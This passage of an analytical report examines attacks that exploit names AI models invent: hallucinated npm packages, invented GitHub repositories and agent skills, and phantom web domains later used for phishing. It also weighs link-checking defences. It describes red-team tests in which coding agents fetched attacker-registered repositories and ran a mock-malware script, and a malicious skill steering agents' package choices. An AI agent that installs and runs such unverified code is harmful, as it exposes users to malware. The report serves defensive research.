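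The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Churilov calls such names "natural slopsquatting targets", which seems too strong for 13 of them. The npm registry removed the malware from those 13 names and now holds them with placeholders, and Socket treated one such placeholder as not exploitable. It is also unclear whether the original attackers were exploiting models. They may have been typosquatting, and a model could have learned the names from the packages or from security reports about them.

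### Invented repositories

A person who copies an install command from a chatbot can look up the package first, but a coding agent can choose a package name, download the software and run it with little or no human involvement.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied this problem on GitHub, where programmers share projects called repositories. A repository's address includes its owner's username, which people often leave out when they ask an agent to download a project. The agent then has to find the username or guess it.

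The researchers asked six models for the command to download 15 popular repositories, 100 times each. For five projects from 2013 to 2018, the models gave the wrong address 0.9 percent of the time. For ten recent projects, mostly too new to be in the models' training data, they gave the wrong address 92.4 percent of the time.

Attackers could exploit fewer of the wrong addresses than the 92 percent figure suggests, because many contained an existing GitHub username or an obvious placeholder. In 27 percent of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that did not exist, so an attacker could have registered that username and published a project under it.

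In one experiment with the coding agent Cursor CLI, the address was right in 877 of the 939 runs that included a web search and in 4 of the 442 that did not. Whether the agent searched depended on the model and on small changes in wording. Gemini 3 Flash searched 99 percent of the time when directly told to "clone" a project (download a copy), but 2 percent of the time when asked to print the command for doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often when asked for the command (49 percent) than when told to clone the project (21 percent).

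To test a complete attack, Spira and colleagues registered the username that models most often invented for one popular project. They then asked six coding assistants to download the project and counted how often each fetched the researchers' version and ran a test script that imitated malware.

| Assistant | Model | Fetched the researchers' version | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
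| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The attack can work on every assistant tested, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate of how often. The 4 successes against Gemini CLI are consistent with a true rate of 8 to 42 percent, and the 13 against Windsurf with a rate of 43 to 82 percent.

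The project was also an unusually good target. Its most common invented address made up 51 to 57 percent of the models' answers on average, while no address made up more than 35 percent for any of the ten recent projects in the main test. Some assistants ran the script only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to use the project.

### Invented skills

Spira and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that installs skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a small bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a task. In 127 of 140 requests, the name OpenClaw sent to ClawHub did not belong to any real skill.

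That is 91 percent, but the researchers chose the 14 skills because their names seemed likely to confuse the assistant, so the rate for ordinary skills could be much lower.

In the attack tests on OpenClaw and two similar assistants, the reported success rates ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Each rate is based on only 10 trials, which the researchers ran by hand, and even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 72 percent. The rates are also estimates rather than counts of complete attacks, because the researchers multiplied the results of two separate tests, one of whether the assistant fetched the wrong skill and one of whether a hostile skill worked once installed. They kept the hostile skill on their own machine so that nobody else could install it.

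Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, ran a much larger survey, with 15,000 prompts and 12 systems. Two thirds of the prompts gave the description of a real skill and asked for its name. The rest came from posts on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. Depending on the system, 6.5 to 62.0 percent of the distinct names were invented, meaning the researchers found no such skill in the registries or on GitHub.

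These rates can't be compared with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues counted each name once, however often a system gave it. If a system recommended one real skill a thousand times and one invented skill once, its rate would be 50 percent. The rates also don't account for how often a system declined to answer. Claude Code named no skill for 91 percent of the prompts and produced only 81 invented names, yet its rate is 34.6 percent.

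The invented share was higher for the forum posts (43.1 percent on average) than for the skill descriptions (29.4 percent). Yuan and colleagues treat the forum result as more realistic. But the posts asked about tools, plugins and extensions in general, and the researchers' instructions turned them into requests for skills. Many of the posts had no matching skill, so the only correct response was to name nothing.

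The counts have a more serious problem. The invented names listed for the 12 systems add up to 18,338, but the analysis of how many names the systems share gives a total of only 6,212 invented recommendations. Both totals can't be right if they cover the same data, and Yuan and colleagues don't reconcile them. If the other two thirds of the 18,338 turned out to be real skills, the published rates would be far too high.

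To measure repetition, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the survey's prompts ten times on each of seven systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, its most common invented name appeared in an average of 7.8 of the 10 runs. For open-weight models, the average was only 1.5 to 2 runs.

Across the seven systems, the 500 most common invented names accounted for 57 percent of invented recommendations. An attacker would probably cover a smaller share, because the researchers chose the names and measured their coverage on the same prompts, and new questions would bring up other names.

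Filters for typosquatting would not help much here. The typical invented skill name was six edits away from the nearest real one, and only 9.3 percent of the invented names were close enough to look like misspellings. The package names that all of Churilov's models invented were close to real names much more often.

Yuan and colleagues also published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code often invented. Claude Code recommended the name again, and when the researchers told it to install the skill, it found and installed their version. This single test, run in an isolated environment, shows that an attacker could get a skill installed this way, but neither study measured how often real users would approve such an installation.

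An attacker may not need to wait for a model to invent a package name. Vaughan describes research on "Dependency Steering", in which a malicious skill leads an agent to recommend a package the attacker chose.

### Who is responsible for fixing it?

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted did not treat the attack as a flaw in their own product. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior". Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw each closed the report as outside the scope of their security programmes. Anthropic noted that the applications tested were other companies' products and directed the researchers to a separate address for reports about model behaviour. They had received no reply from that address when they wrote the paper.

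These replies are partly fair. GitHub can't know which unused names a model will invent, and a model developer doesn't control whether another company's agent searches before it downloads. But each company controls one part of the problem, and an attacker benefits if none of them acts. The search results suggest that agent makers could do the most with the least effort, by requiring a search before any download.

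A few companies were more receptive. Google filed a bug report with the product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a risk and was considering reserving the riskiest ones, but argued that its security scans would block a malicious skill. Spira and colleagues doubt this, citing other researchers who bypassed such scans with simple techniques and found 824 malicious skills on the marketplace.

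### What happened in the known incidents

People also refer to packages that don't exist, so a missing package doesn't prove that a model invented its name. In *npx Confusion*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen describes following a database tool's official documentation and finding a command to run a package that nobody had published. To show that an incident was slopsquatting, an investigator needs evidence that a model produced the name, such as the model's output, but security companies have often used the label without such evidence.

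The name react-codeshift is the best-supported case of an invented package name that spread, but it caused no known harm. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports finding it in 237 GitHub repositories, in instructions for agents to download and run the package. No such package existed, so Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

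Eriksen traced all the copies to one change to a GitHub project in October 2025, which had added 47 skills written by a language model. A model therefore probably invented the name, but Eriksen did not show one producing it. A later article by Aikido, Eriksen's employer, presents the files' origin as a guess: "We can guess that an AI was asked". About 100 of the 237 repositories were direct copies of the original project, and one user had pasted the file into more than 30 others, so the name was not invented separately in each repository.

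The placeholder got about 74 downloads in an initial burst, which Eriksen attributes to scanners and mirrors, and then one to four a day. Eriksen thinks the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, since new packages usually get no downloads after the first day, but the published figures cover less than a week and don't show who made the requests.

By Eriksen's own account, the name was already in more than 200 repositories before Eriksen registered it, which is how Eriksen noticed it. Later accounts have changed the story. DZone's version says the name spread to 237 repositories within weeks of the registration.

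**unused-imports.** This package was real malware, but its link to language models is weak. Koi Security (2025) found 126 malicious npm packages, including `unused-imports`, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The packages stole login credentials from programmers' computers. OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists `unused-imports` as malicious. Endor Labs (2026) later found 88 more packages from the same campaign, 81 of which were still available when it published its findings.

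Koi Security claims that the attacker chose package names that AI assistants invent and that programmers installed the packages on an assistant's advice, but it shows no output from any assistant. Its three examples are real package names without their usual prefix, such as `unused-imports` for `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A model could make that mistake, but so could a person, because programmers routinely leave out the prefix when they refer to these plugins in settings files.

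Many other names on Koi Security's list begin with the name of a company, such as Airbnb or Twilio, which fits dependency confusion at least as well as invention by a model. The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* (2025) reports 86,434 downloads in total, or about 690 per package, but an unknown share came from scanners.

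The August 2026 npm campaign was probably mislabeled as slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* presents the label as fact in its headline, but its text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting" names. OpenSourceMalware offers no evidence that a model produced any of them. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the quoted wording, attributing it to OpenSourceMalware researcher Paul McCarty.

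Two other security companies examined the campaign. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an attacker who generated package names automatically by combining a few recurring terms with other words. The report doesn't mention language models inventing the names.

CloudSEK (2026) counted 993 packages and concluded that their names copy those of internal packages at T-Bank, a Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff. By its count, 850 of the names carry prefixes associated with the bank, and some contain detailed names of internal services that an outsider could hardly guess. If CloudSEK is right, the campaign was a dependency confusion attack. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains that the public package in such attacks often carries a very high version number so that a company's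 software will choose it over the internal one.

The malware's behavior supports CloudSEK's explanation. Before contacting the attacker's servers, it tries to reach a server on the bank's internal network and continues only if that server responds. OpenSourceMalware had found that server's address in the code but could not tell whether it was a target, a connection test or a decoy.

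## Can attackers exploit web domains that models invent?

Anyone can register a web domain that a model has invented if nobody owns it yet. Security companies have shown that models invent many such domains, and that criminals later registered a few of them for phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or card details). But no published case shows that the criminals got the names from a model, or that a chatbot sent anyone to their sites.

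### Which addresses an outsider can take over

A phantom domain is a domain that models invent for a real organisation and that an outsider could register. Many fabricated links don't contain one, because the model invented only a path or subdomain on a domain that already has an owner. The table again uses the fictional city of Port Ellery as an example.

| Invented address | Invented part | Who could put a page there |
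|---|---|---|
| `portellery.example/permits/login` | Path | Only the city |
| `permits.portellery.example` | Subdomain | Only the city |
| `portellery-permits.example` | Domain | Anyone who buys the domain |
| `freesites.example/portellery-permits` | Path on a site builder | Anyone with an account there |

The last row is an exception to the rule about paths. Some services let customers choose their own names on a shared domain, as GitHub does with usernames, which made the attack by Spira and colleagues possible. Other services give away or sell subdomains. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 95,769 phishing attacks that used such a service between February and April 2026, about 9 percent of all attacks reported.

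A dead link can also become dangerous if the domain's owner stops paying for it. *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* describes a 2021 case in which attackers registered the lapsed domain of a defunct WordPress plugin and used it to spread malicious code.

### Why a new domain gets past filters

Security filters rely heavily on a domain's reputation. Blocklists contain domains that people have already reported, and reputation scores are based on past behaviour, so a newly registered domain has no reports or history for filters to use. *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this a "zero-reputation bypass". In the cases it describes, malicious pages appeared within hours of registration.

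Every new domain starts with a clean record, wherever its name came from, and attackers have long taken advantage of that. Unit 42, however, presents the clean record as an advantage that phantom domains have over older kinds of phishing, because the name comes from the model's own vocabulary. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.36 million domains that attackers had apparently created and that the scanning service VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026. Among those with a usable registration date, the median age when VirusTotal first recorded them was 60 days, and only 7.4 percent were at most a day old. Some of the domains had probably sat unused for weeks, so the 60 days don't measure how long victims were at risk.

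A phantom domain gives attackers a new way to deliver a phishing link. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then persuade someone who wasn't expecting it, but a chatbot's user has asked for the address and has some reason to trust the answer.

### Asking a model where to log in

In July 2025, the anti-phishing company Netcraft published the results of a small test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family ordinary questions about where to log in to 50 brands. In one prompt, the user had lost a bookmark and wanted the brand's login page. The models gave 131 different hostnames (the domain plus any subdomain) on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

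The brands didn't own 34 percent of the 97 domains. Netcraft's summary and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) instead apply this widely quoted figure to the 131 hostnames.

A bigger problem is that Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, as Yuan and colleagues did with invented skills. The share of wrong answers may be far lower than the share of wrong domains. The count therefore doesn't support Netcraft's conclusions that the model was right two thirds of the time and that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own.

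The 28 domains also include parked ones, which already have an owner and usually show only a placeholder or advertisements. An outsider could therefore probably have registered fewer than 28, but the post doesn't give the number.

Netcraft reports that models gave wrong addresses more often for credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms than for global brands, though it gives no figures. This is probably because the smaller organisations' addresses appear less often in training text. The customers most likely to get a wrong address are therefore those of organisations with less money to spend on fighting phishing.

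### A much larger search

Unit 42 set out to find as many phantom domains as it could. Its system worked in four steps:

1. An AI agent researched the products, portals and developer pages of 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about them, an average of about 750 per brand.
2. Two small models, released in April and June 2025, answered the prompts at three "temperatures", settings that control how random a model's choice of words is. The report does not name the models.
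3. Software collected every address in the answers and checked whether it existed, who owned the domain and whether security systems considered it malicious.
4. Unregistered domains went on a watchlist, and the system raised an alert when anyone registered one.

| Result | Distinct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All addresses collected | About 2.1 million | 100% |
| No such address | 809,455 | 37.3% |
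| High risk, such as parked domains | 41,313 | 1.9% |
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |

The 37.3 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to make models invent things. The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise or defer to a user who claims authority. One published prompt is a request for the "administrative dashboard" of a postal marketplace's campaigns, a page that a customer would never need and that may not have a public address. The researchers also discarded answers that lacked an address or included an admission of ignorance. Both models were small, and the report doesn't mention giving them web search.

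Comparisons within the study are more informative. Of the addresses one model gave, 44.6 percent did not exist, compared with 27.5 percent for the other, so the choice of model matters a lot. Lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random, reduced the rate from 43.1 percent at the highest setting to 32.5 percent at the middle one, but the rate at the lowest setting was 34.6 percent.

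About two thirds of the 13,229 malicious addresses were linked to malware and 16 percent to phishing, but some may not have been invented by a model. Unit 42 labels them "hallucinated", but a model can also repeat a real malicious address that it saw in training. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found malicious addresses in an average of 4.24 percent of the code that production models from 2024 wrote in response to developer-style requests. Unit 42's report doesn't include the number needed to measure the attack, which is how many of the 13,229 addresses a model invented and an attacker then registered.

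### How many of the domains could someone register?

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered phantom domains, but that figure is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the 809,455 addresses that didn't exist.

| Invented part | Share of non-existent addresses | Open to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 49.7% | No |
| Subdomain | 39.5% | No |
| Domain | 10.8% (about 87,630) | Yes |

The first two groups are on domains that somebody already owns, according to the report's definitions. The published total is therefore nearly three times the number of domains left to register, which is at most 87,630 and lower if several addresses share a domain.

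The 250,000 figure may include every distinct domain in the 809,455 addresses, even those that already have owners. Unit 42 says the addresses contain about that many distinct domains, but it also says all of those domains can be registered. The first group is also puzzling, because an invented path on a working site should produce a 404 error, not a failed DNS lookup.

Even the lower figure would give an attacker plenty of choice, at up to 96 domains per brand.

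### The domains that criminals registered

The report's most important evidence is six domains that the models produced and that criminals used or someone re-registered after an earlier owner let them lapse.

| Organisation imitated | End of the domain name | When someone registered it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | Not disclosed | 23 days after the models produced it | Stealing card and identity details |
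| National postal service | `post-app` | 51 days after | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | `-login` | 45 days after | Stealing passwords |
| Rival betting company | `-es` | 40 days after | Same as above |
| Regional European bank | `empresas` | 35 days after, as a re-registration | Not described |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | `business` | 11 months before | Stealing IT staff's passwords |

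In the first and most detailed case, the two models produced 13 addresses on 8 March 2026 on a domain resembling that of the postal marketplace. They produced them at every temperature, including the lowest, which suggests that the name was a stable guess. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and used a phishing kit called Montana Empire to put up a copy of the marketplace. The kit collected card details and identity documents, and it had a control panel that let its operator handle victims' one-time passwords. The watchlist detected the registration the same day.

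These cases show that a model can name a domain weeks before a criminal registers it. Unit 42 makes the stronger claim that attackers are registering invented domains to intercept traffic from AI systems. Palo Alto Networks sells products that it says protect against this, so the claim needs more support than the company's own interpretation of six examples.

### Did the attackers get the names from models?

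Criminals were choosing names like these long before chatbots existed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) studied "combosquatting", which means registering a well-known brand name with extra words attached. It found 2.7 million such domains for 268 trademarks in almost six years of DNS records, though not all of them were malicious. Attackers tended to choose words related to the brand's business, and 40 percent of the domains added just one word or other element to the brand name. The paper's example, `youtube-login`, has the same ending as one of the betting domains. Commenting on the 2025 login test, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace also told Security Magazine that the tactic was not new.

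Models learn naming habits from text that people wrote, and criminals pick names that people will find believable, so both can arrive at the same name without either copying the other. In the case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, 11 months before the test produced it. Unit 42 treats this as confirmation of its theory, but it says that in such cases models and attackers "independently converged" on a name, which is different from claiming that attackers take names from models.

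The report also argues that the models could not have learned the malicious domains in training, because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. That can't be right for this bank's domain, since one of the models came out in June 2025. The European bank's domain had also been registered before, so a model might have seen it. The argument is sound for the other four domains, but it doesn't show that the attackers got them from a model.

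Chance could easily produce a few matches. Mashood and Nabeel found 114,034 attacker-created domains that contained a brand name, covering 2,569 brands. WhatsApp accounted for 19,511 of these. The study attributed another 5,900 to Logitech, but its search term, "logi", also matches every domain containing "login". The other brands averaged about 35 domains each over five months.

Suppose that attackers registered 35 domains for each of the 913 brands and that the watchlist held 96 names per brand. Suppose also that attackers and models chose independently from a million equally plausible names for each brand. The expected number of matches would be

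913 × 35 × 96 / 1,000,000 ≈ 3

With 100,000 plausible names per brand, chance alone would produce about 31 matches. Real choices cluster around words such as "login", which makes matches even more likely. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different brands, but it shows that six matches are not evidence of copying.

A much larger number of matches might be evidence that attackers use models to choose domain names. Unit 42 presents its cases as examples and doesn't report how many domains on its watchlist anyone registered, or how many of those registrations were harmless. Churilov did publish that kind of count for invented package names. A better test would compare the watchlist with a second list of equally plausible names that models don't produce. If attackers were using models to choose names, they should register more from the watchlist.

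Details of individual cases don't establish that attackers chose domains because models had invented them. The server that hosted Montana Empire contained a project folder from an AI coding assistant, and session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy the real store and write the kit's software. Unit 42 concludes that a model's prediction led both the attacker and the researchers to the domain, but nothing it describes from the logs is about how the attacker chose the name. One person or group registered the two betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, which looks like ordinary bulk phishing. By Mashood and Nabeel's count, 78 percent of attacker-created domains belonged to a batch of at least five from the same registrar on the same day.

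### Did a chatbot send anyone to these sites?

The report contains no data on where the sites' visitors came from. The criminals may have sent their links by text message or email, as other phishing groups do.

Researchers have already run a relevant experiment on "phantom domains", unregistered domains that people link to by mistake, usually because of a typing error. Their paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (2024), reports more than 572,000 such domains ending in .com. The researchers bought 51 of them and passively recorded the traffic. They report in The Conversation that 88 percent of these received more visits than similar new domains with no mistaken links pointing to them, and some received up to ten times as many. The comparison matters because automated scanners visit every new domain.

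Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with domains that chatbots invent, so the number of people at risk is unknown. The experiment would be cheap, and website statistics can often identify visitors who arrive from an AI assistant, as Law's study of clicked links shows.

The phishing sites were real, but the evidence doesn't connect any credential theft to a model's answer. Some accounts still treat that harm as established. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's monitor of AI incidents, says the attacks have resulted in credential theft.

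### Is it enough that the names are predictable?

Despite these objections, a user who follows a bad link is in the same danger whether the criminal got the domain name from a model or thought of it independently. If models regularly produce a name and a criminal owns it, some users may end up on the criminal's site. Agents add to the risk because they can open an address without a person looking at it first.

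The reply holds only if models produce the name when people ask ordinary questions. The 2025 login test suggests that they do, at least with models that lack search and with smaller brands. The 2026 study is weaker evidence of this because its prompts were artificial. Still, one of its published prompts was a request for the marketplace's billing portal, which a real customer might want, and the model answered with an address on the domain that the criminal later registered.

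Predictability also helps defenders, who can ask models for likely names, watch for anyone registering them, and inspect each new site before it has a reputation. In CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, the computer scientist Nabil Benamar argues that this is probably the best approach for now, since nobody can guarantee that users or agents will check an address.

Unit 42 didn't compare the models' lists with older methods, so it is less clear how much the models add. Security companies can already search new registrations for brand names. Judging by the partly redacted list, at least five of the six domains consisted of a recognisable name and a common ending, so such a search would probably have found them too. A model's list could still help an analyst decide which suspicious registrations to look at first, and it might catch names that don't contain the brand.

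An organisation could instead buy the domains itself. Netcraft, which sells monitoring and takedown services, calls this impractical because models will always invent more. An organisation cannot register every name a model might invent, but it can register the few that several models give repeatedly. At less than $20 each, the price in the study of mistaken links, even 96 domains would cost under $2,000, a small sum for a bank. Registering the domains prevents anyone else from using them, whereas a watchlist detects a hostile site only after someone has registered it and protects only people whose software receives the warning.

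## Does testing whether links open reduce the harm?

Testing whether links open removes most broken ones with little effort, and it helps most when a model has answered from memory. It doesn't catch working links that don't support the sentences citing them, which are the more common defect in current search systems. It also fails when an attacker has registered a domain name that a model invented, because the link then opens and passes the test.

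### Letting models test their own links

The best evidence for reachability checks, which automatically test whether a link opens or a name is registered, comes from an experiment by Rao and colleagues. They gave three models expert questions from the ExpertQA set and their tool, urlhealth. Each model could test its candidate links, change the list and test again.

On 435 questions, the share of GPT-5.1's links that did not resolve fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one fell from 6.1 to 0.1 percent and the other from 4.9 to 0.8 percent.

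According to its PyPI page, *urlhealth* labels a link LIVE if it returns a 200, DEAD if it returns a 404 but has a copy in the Wayback Machine, LIKELY_HALLUCINATED if it returns a 404 and has no copy there, and UNKNOWN for any other result. For DEAD links, it also supplies the copy's address.

Testing a link doesn't require a language model, so it takes almost no computing. The repeated revisions take more. Gemini averaged 1.6 rounds per question, GPT-5.1 2.5 and Claude 4.1. Rao and colleagues attribute Claude's extra rounds to its long lists, which took longer to check, rather than to more bad links.

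The urlhealth tool helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary run, the small model GPT-5-nano called the tool but then proposed the flagged links again. It took up to 14 rounds per question, yet 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers still failed, including 48 that the tool had labeled as likely hallucinated. Software that automatically deleted flagged links would avoid this problem.

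### How large was the improvement?

The detailed results are less impressive than the headline figures.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per question | 18.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Live | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Dead | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Likely fabricated | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Unknown | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

For GPT-5.1, the dead and likely fabricated links add up to 2.4 percent, four times the headline figure of 0.6 percent. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different links. The table's percentages are shares of all links a model proposed, while an appendix gives 0.6 percent as the rate in final answers.

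That explanation doesn't fully work. If 16 percent of links in first drafts failed, the table's 116 or so failures could have come from at most about 725 such links, or 15 percent of the 4,829 that GPT-5.1 proposed. The 16.0 percent may therefore come from a separate run without the tool. Alternatively, the headline figure may have left out the fabricated links by mistake, since 0.6 percent is also the share of dead links alone. But that wouldn't explain the 0.8 percent reported for one of the other two models, which is higher than either of those models' share of dead links. If 2.4 percent is the right figure, GPT-5.1's failure rate fell about sevenfold instead of 27-fold.

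The starting failure rate is also uncertain. In the larger survey, 8.5 percent of GPT-5.1's links failed, about half the rate at the start of this experiment. The survey counted links differently. The Claude run also hit a monthly usage limit, so the 435 questions were the first ones that all three runs had in common rather than a random sample.

The unknown links matter more than either discrepancy. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the survey's unknown links in a real browser and found that 8.5 percent of Claude's, 13.5 percent of Gemini's and 11.0 percent of GPT-5.1's were dead. At those rates, the experiment's unknown links would add failures equal to 1.7 percent of all Claude's links, 1.4 percent of Gemini's and 2.2 percent of GPT-5.1's. For Claude and Gemini, that is at least twice as many as the tool identified. The claim that failures fell below 1 percent therefore holds only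 for links the tool could classify. GPT-5.1's failure rate would still fall substantially, from 16 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

### Did the models find better sources?

A model can fix a failed link by finding another source or by deleting the citation. Both count as success in this experiment because the results cover only whether the remaining links open, so a model that cited nothing would have a perfect score.

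The number of links per question is a rough check on whether models lowered their failure rates by deleting citations. Gemini had 11 links per question in the survey and 9.7 here, so it doesn't seem to have achieved its low failure rate by deleting most of its citations. GPT-5.1 fell from 46 to 11, but that comparison is less fair because the survey's count for GPT-5.1, unlike Gemini's, included search results that the model never cited.

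The experiment did not check whether the replacement links supported the sentences that cited them. A model that needs a link for a sentence it has already written can search until it finds a page on the topic that opens. That page may not support the sentence, especially if the model wrote the sentence from memory.

### What a clean list still contains

Suppose a system produces 1,000 links, of which 50 are fabricated, 50 are dead and 900 open. Of the 900 that open, 270 lead to pages that don't support the claim. A link is sound if it opens and the page supports the claim.

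| | Before the check | After deleting failed links |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 50 | 0 |
| Dead | 50 | 0 |
| Opens, no support | 270 | 270 |
| Sound | 630 | 630 |
| All links | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share that open | 90% | 100% |
| Share that are sound | 63% | 70% |

The check removes 100 of 370 defects, or 27 percent. Every remaining link now passes, yet three in ten are still bad.

Replacing the failed links can increase the number of defects that nobody will notice. If the system finds 100 new links that open, and 30 percent of them also lack support, the share of sound links is again 70 percent, but the number of bad links that pass rises from 270 to 300. If 70 percent of the dead pages supported their claims, deleting the dead links discards 35 good sources that archived copies might have restored.

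In general, if a share *F* of links fails to open and a share *S* is sound, deleting those that fail removes *F*/(1 − *S*) of the defects and raises the sound share to *S*/(1 − *F*). Onweller and colleagues measured both shares for research agents, so their results can replace the invented numbers.

| Model | Links that fail | Sound before | Defects removed | Sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Under 0.1% | 47.7% | About 0.1% | 47.7% |
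| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 48.5% | 11% | 51.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.2% | 34.3% | 29% | 42.5% |

Testing whether links open barely helps with GPT-5.4, because nearly all its links already work. The shares of sound links may be somewhat too low, since a language model judged whether claims were supported and had to count uncertain cases as unsupported. Even so, the example's figure of 270 unsupported links seems too low for these models.

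Onweller and colleagues also found that as GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, nearly all its links kept opening, but the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent. Testing only whether the links opened would have missed this drop.

Testing whether links open helps much more when a model answers from memory. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 links are fabricated, which is within the range that Wu and colleagues found for medical questions, and 180 of the other 600 do not support the claims they are cited for. Deleting the links that fail to open then removes 69 percent of the bad links and raises the share of good ones from 42 to 70 percent.

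An identifier, like a link, can be real and still lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, checked whether the article and trial numbers that models cited existed, and then whether the sources supported the claims. Of 4,649 real identifiers, 37.4 percent led to a source that supported the claim, 46.7 percent to one that partly supported it and 15.9 percent to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6 percent, so the exact share is uncertain.

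A fabricated reference can also have a real PubMed number. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, but their PubMed numbers belonged to real, unrelated papers, so checking only whether the numbers existed would not have exposed any of them.

### When a stranger registers the name

In the cases so far, a link that opens is too little reassurance. When a model invents a name that outsiders can register, a link that opens can even be a sign of danger, because an outsider may have registered the name.

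Suppose a chatbot invents the package name `portellery-maps`. While nobody owns the name, the check raises a warning, even though the install command is harmless. Once an attacker registers the name, the command becomes harmful and the warning disappears.

Monday's warning adds little protection, because the package manager would have failed to install a missing package anyway. The warning can still stop a wrong name from spreading into other people's instructions, the way react-codeshift spread.

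Web addresses follow the same pattern if the model invented the domain.

| Invented item | Before anyone registers it | After an attacker registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Package name | Not found | Found |
| Domain | UNKNOWN, because the connection fails | LIVE |
| Path on someone else's site | Usually LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | An outsider can't register it |

Under urlhealth's rules, an invented domain that someone registers for phishing goes from UNKNOWN to LIVE without being labeled as likely hallucinated. If the web host later removes the phishing page and returns a 404, and the Wayback Machine has saved a copy, the label becomes DEAD. The tool then supplies the address of the archived phishing page as if it were a lost source. The check is still useful for invented paths on real domains.

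Among the 24 unpublished names in Churilov's data that someone later registered, the median time to registration was 89 days and the shortest was 13. A test result can therefore go out of date within two weeks.

Churilov could still identify the registered names as inventions by comparing dates. If a package was registered after the model named it, the model can't have learned the name from that package. This comparison requires a record of when the model wrote the name, and it fails if the attacker registered the name first.

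### Looking at more than existence

Some tools check registered packages for signs that they are suspicious. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, call a plain registry lookup "structurally blind" to an invented name that someone has registered. They added a second test based on a package's age, number of releases, author and description, and tried it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models.

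The second test raised ten extra warnings, all about the same two packages. Both were recent and named no author, but Hillah and colleagues stress that they may be legitimate, and the tool gave each only about a 30 percent chance of being a hallucination. The reported significance (*p* = 0.002) is not very informative because it treats the ten warnings as separate observations, and because the second test could only add warnings, so the difference could not have gone the other way. The experiment shows that package details can prompt a closer look, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they would catch.

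Raj and Sahu (2026) make a bolder claim about the same approach in *Names Can Hurt*. Their detector flagged package names 179 times in code from two Llama models, and 90 of those flags were for names already on PyPI. They conclude that about half of the models' hallucinated recommendations were already registered as "squats or low-quality lookalikes", which an existence test would have passed.

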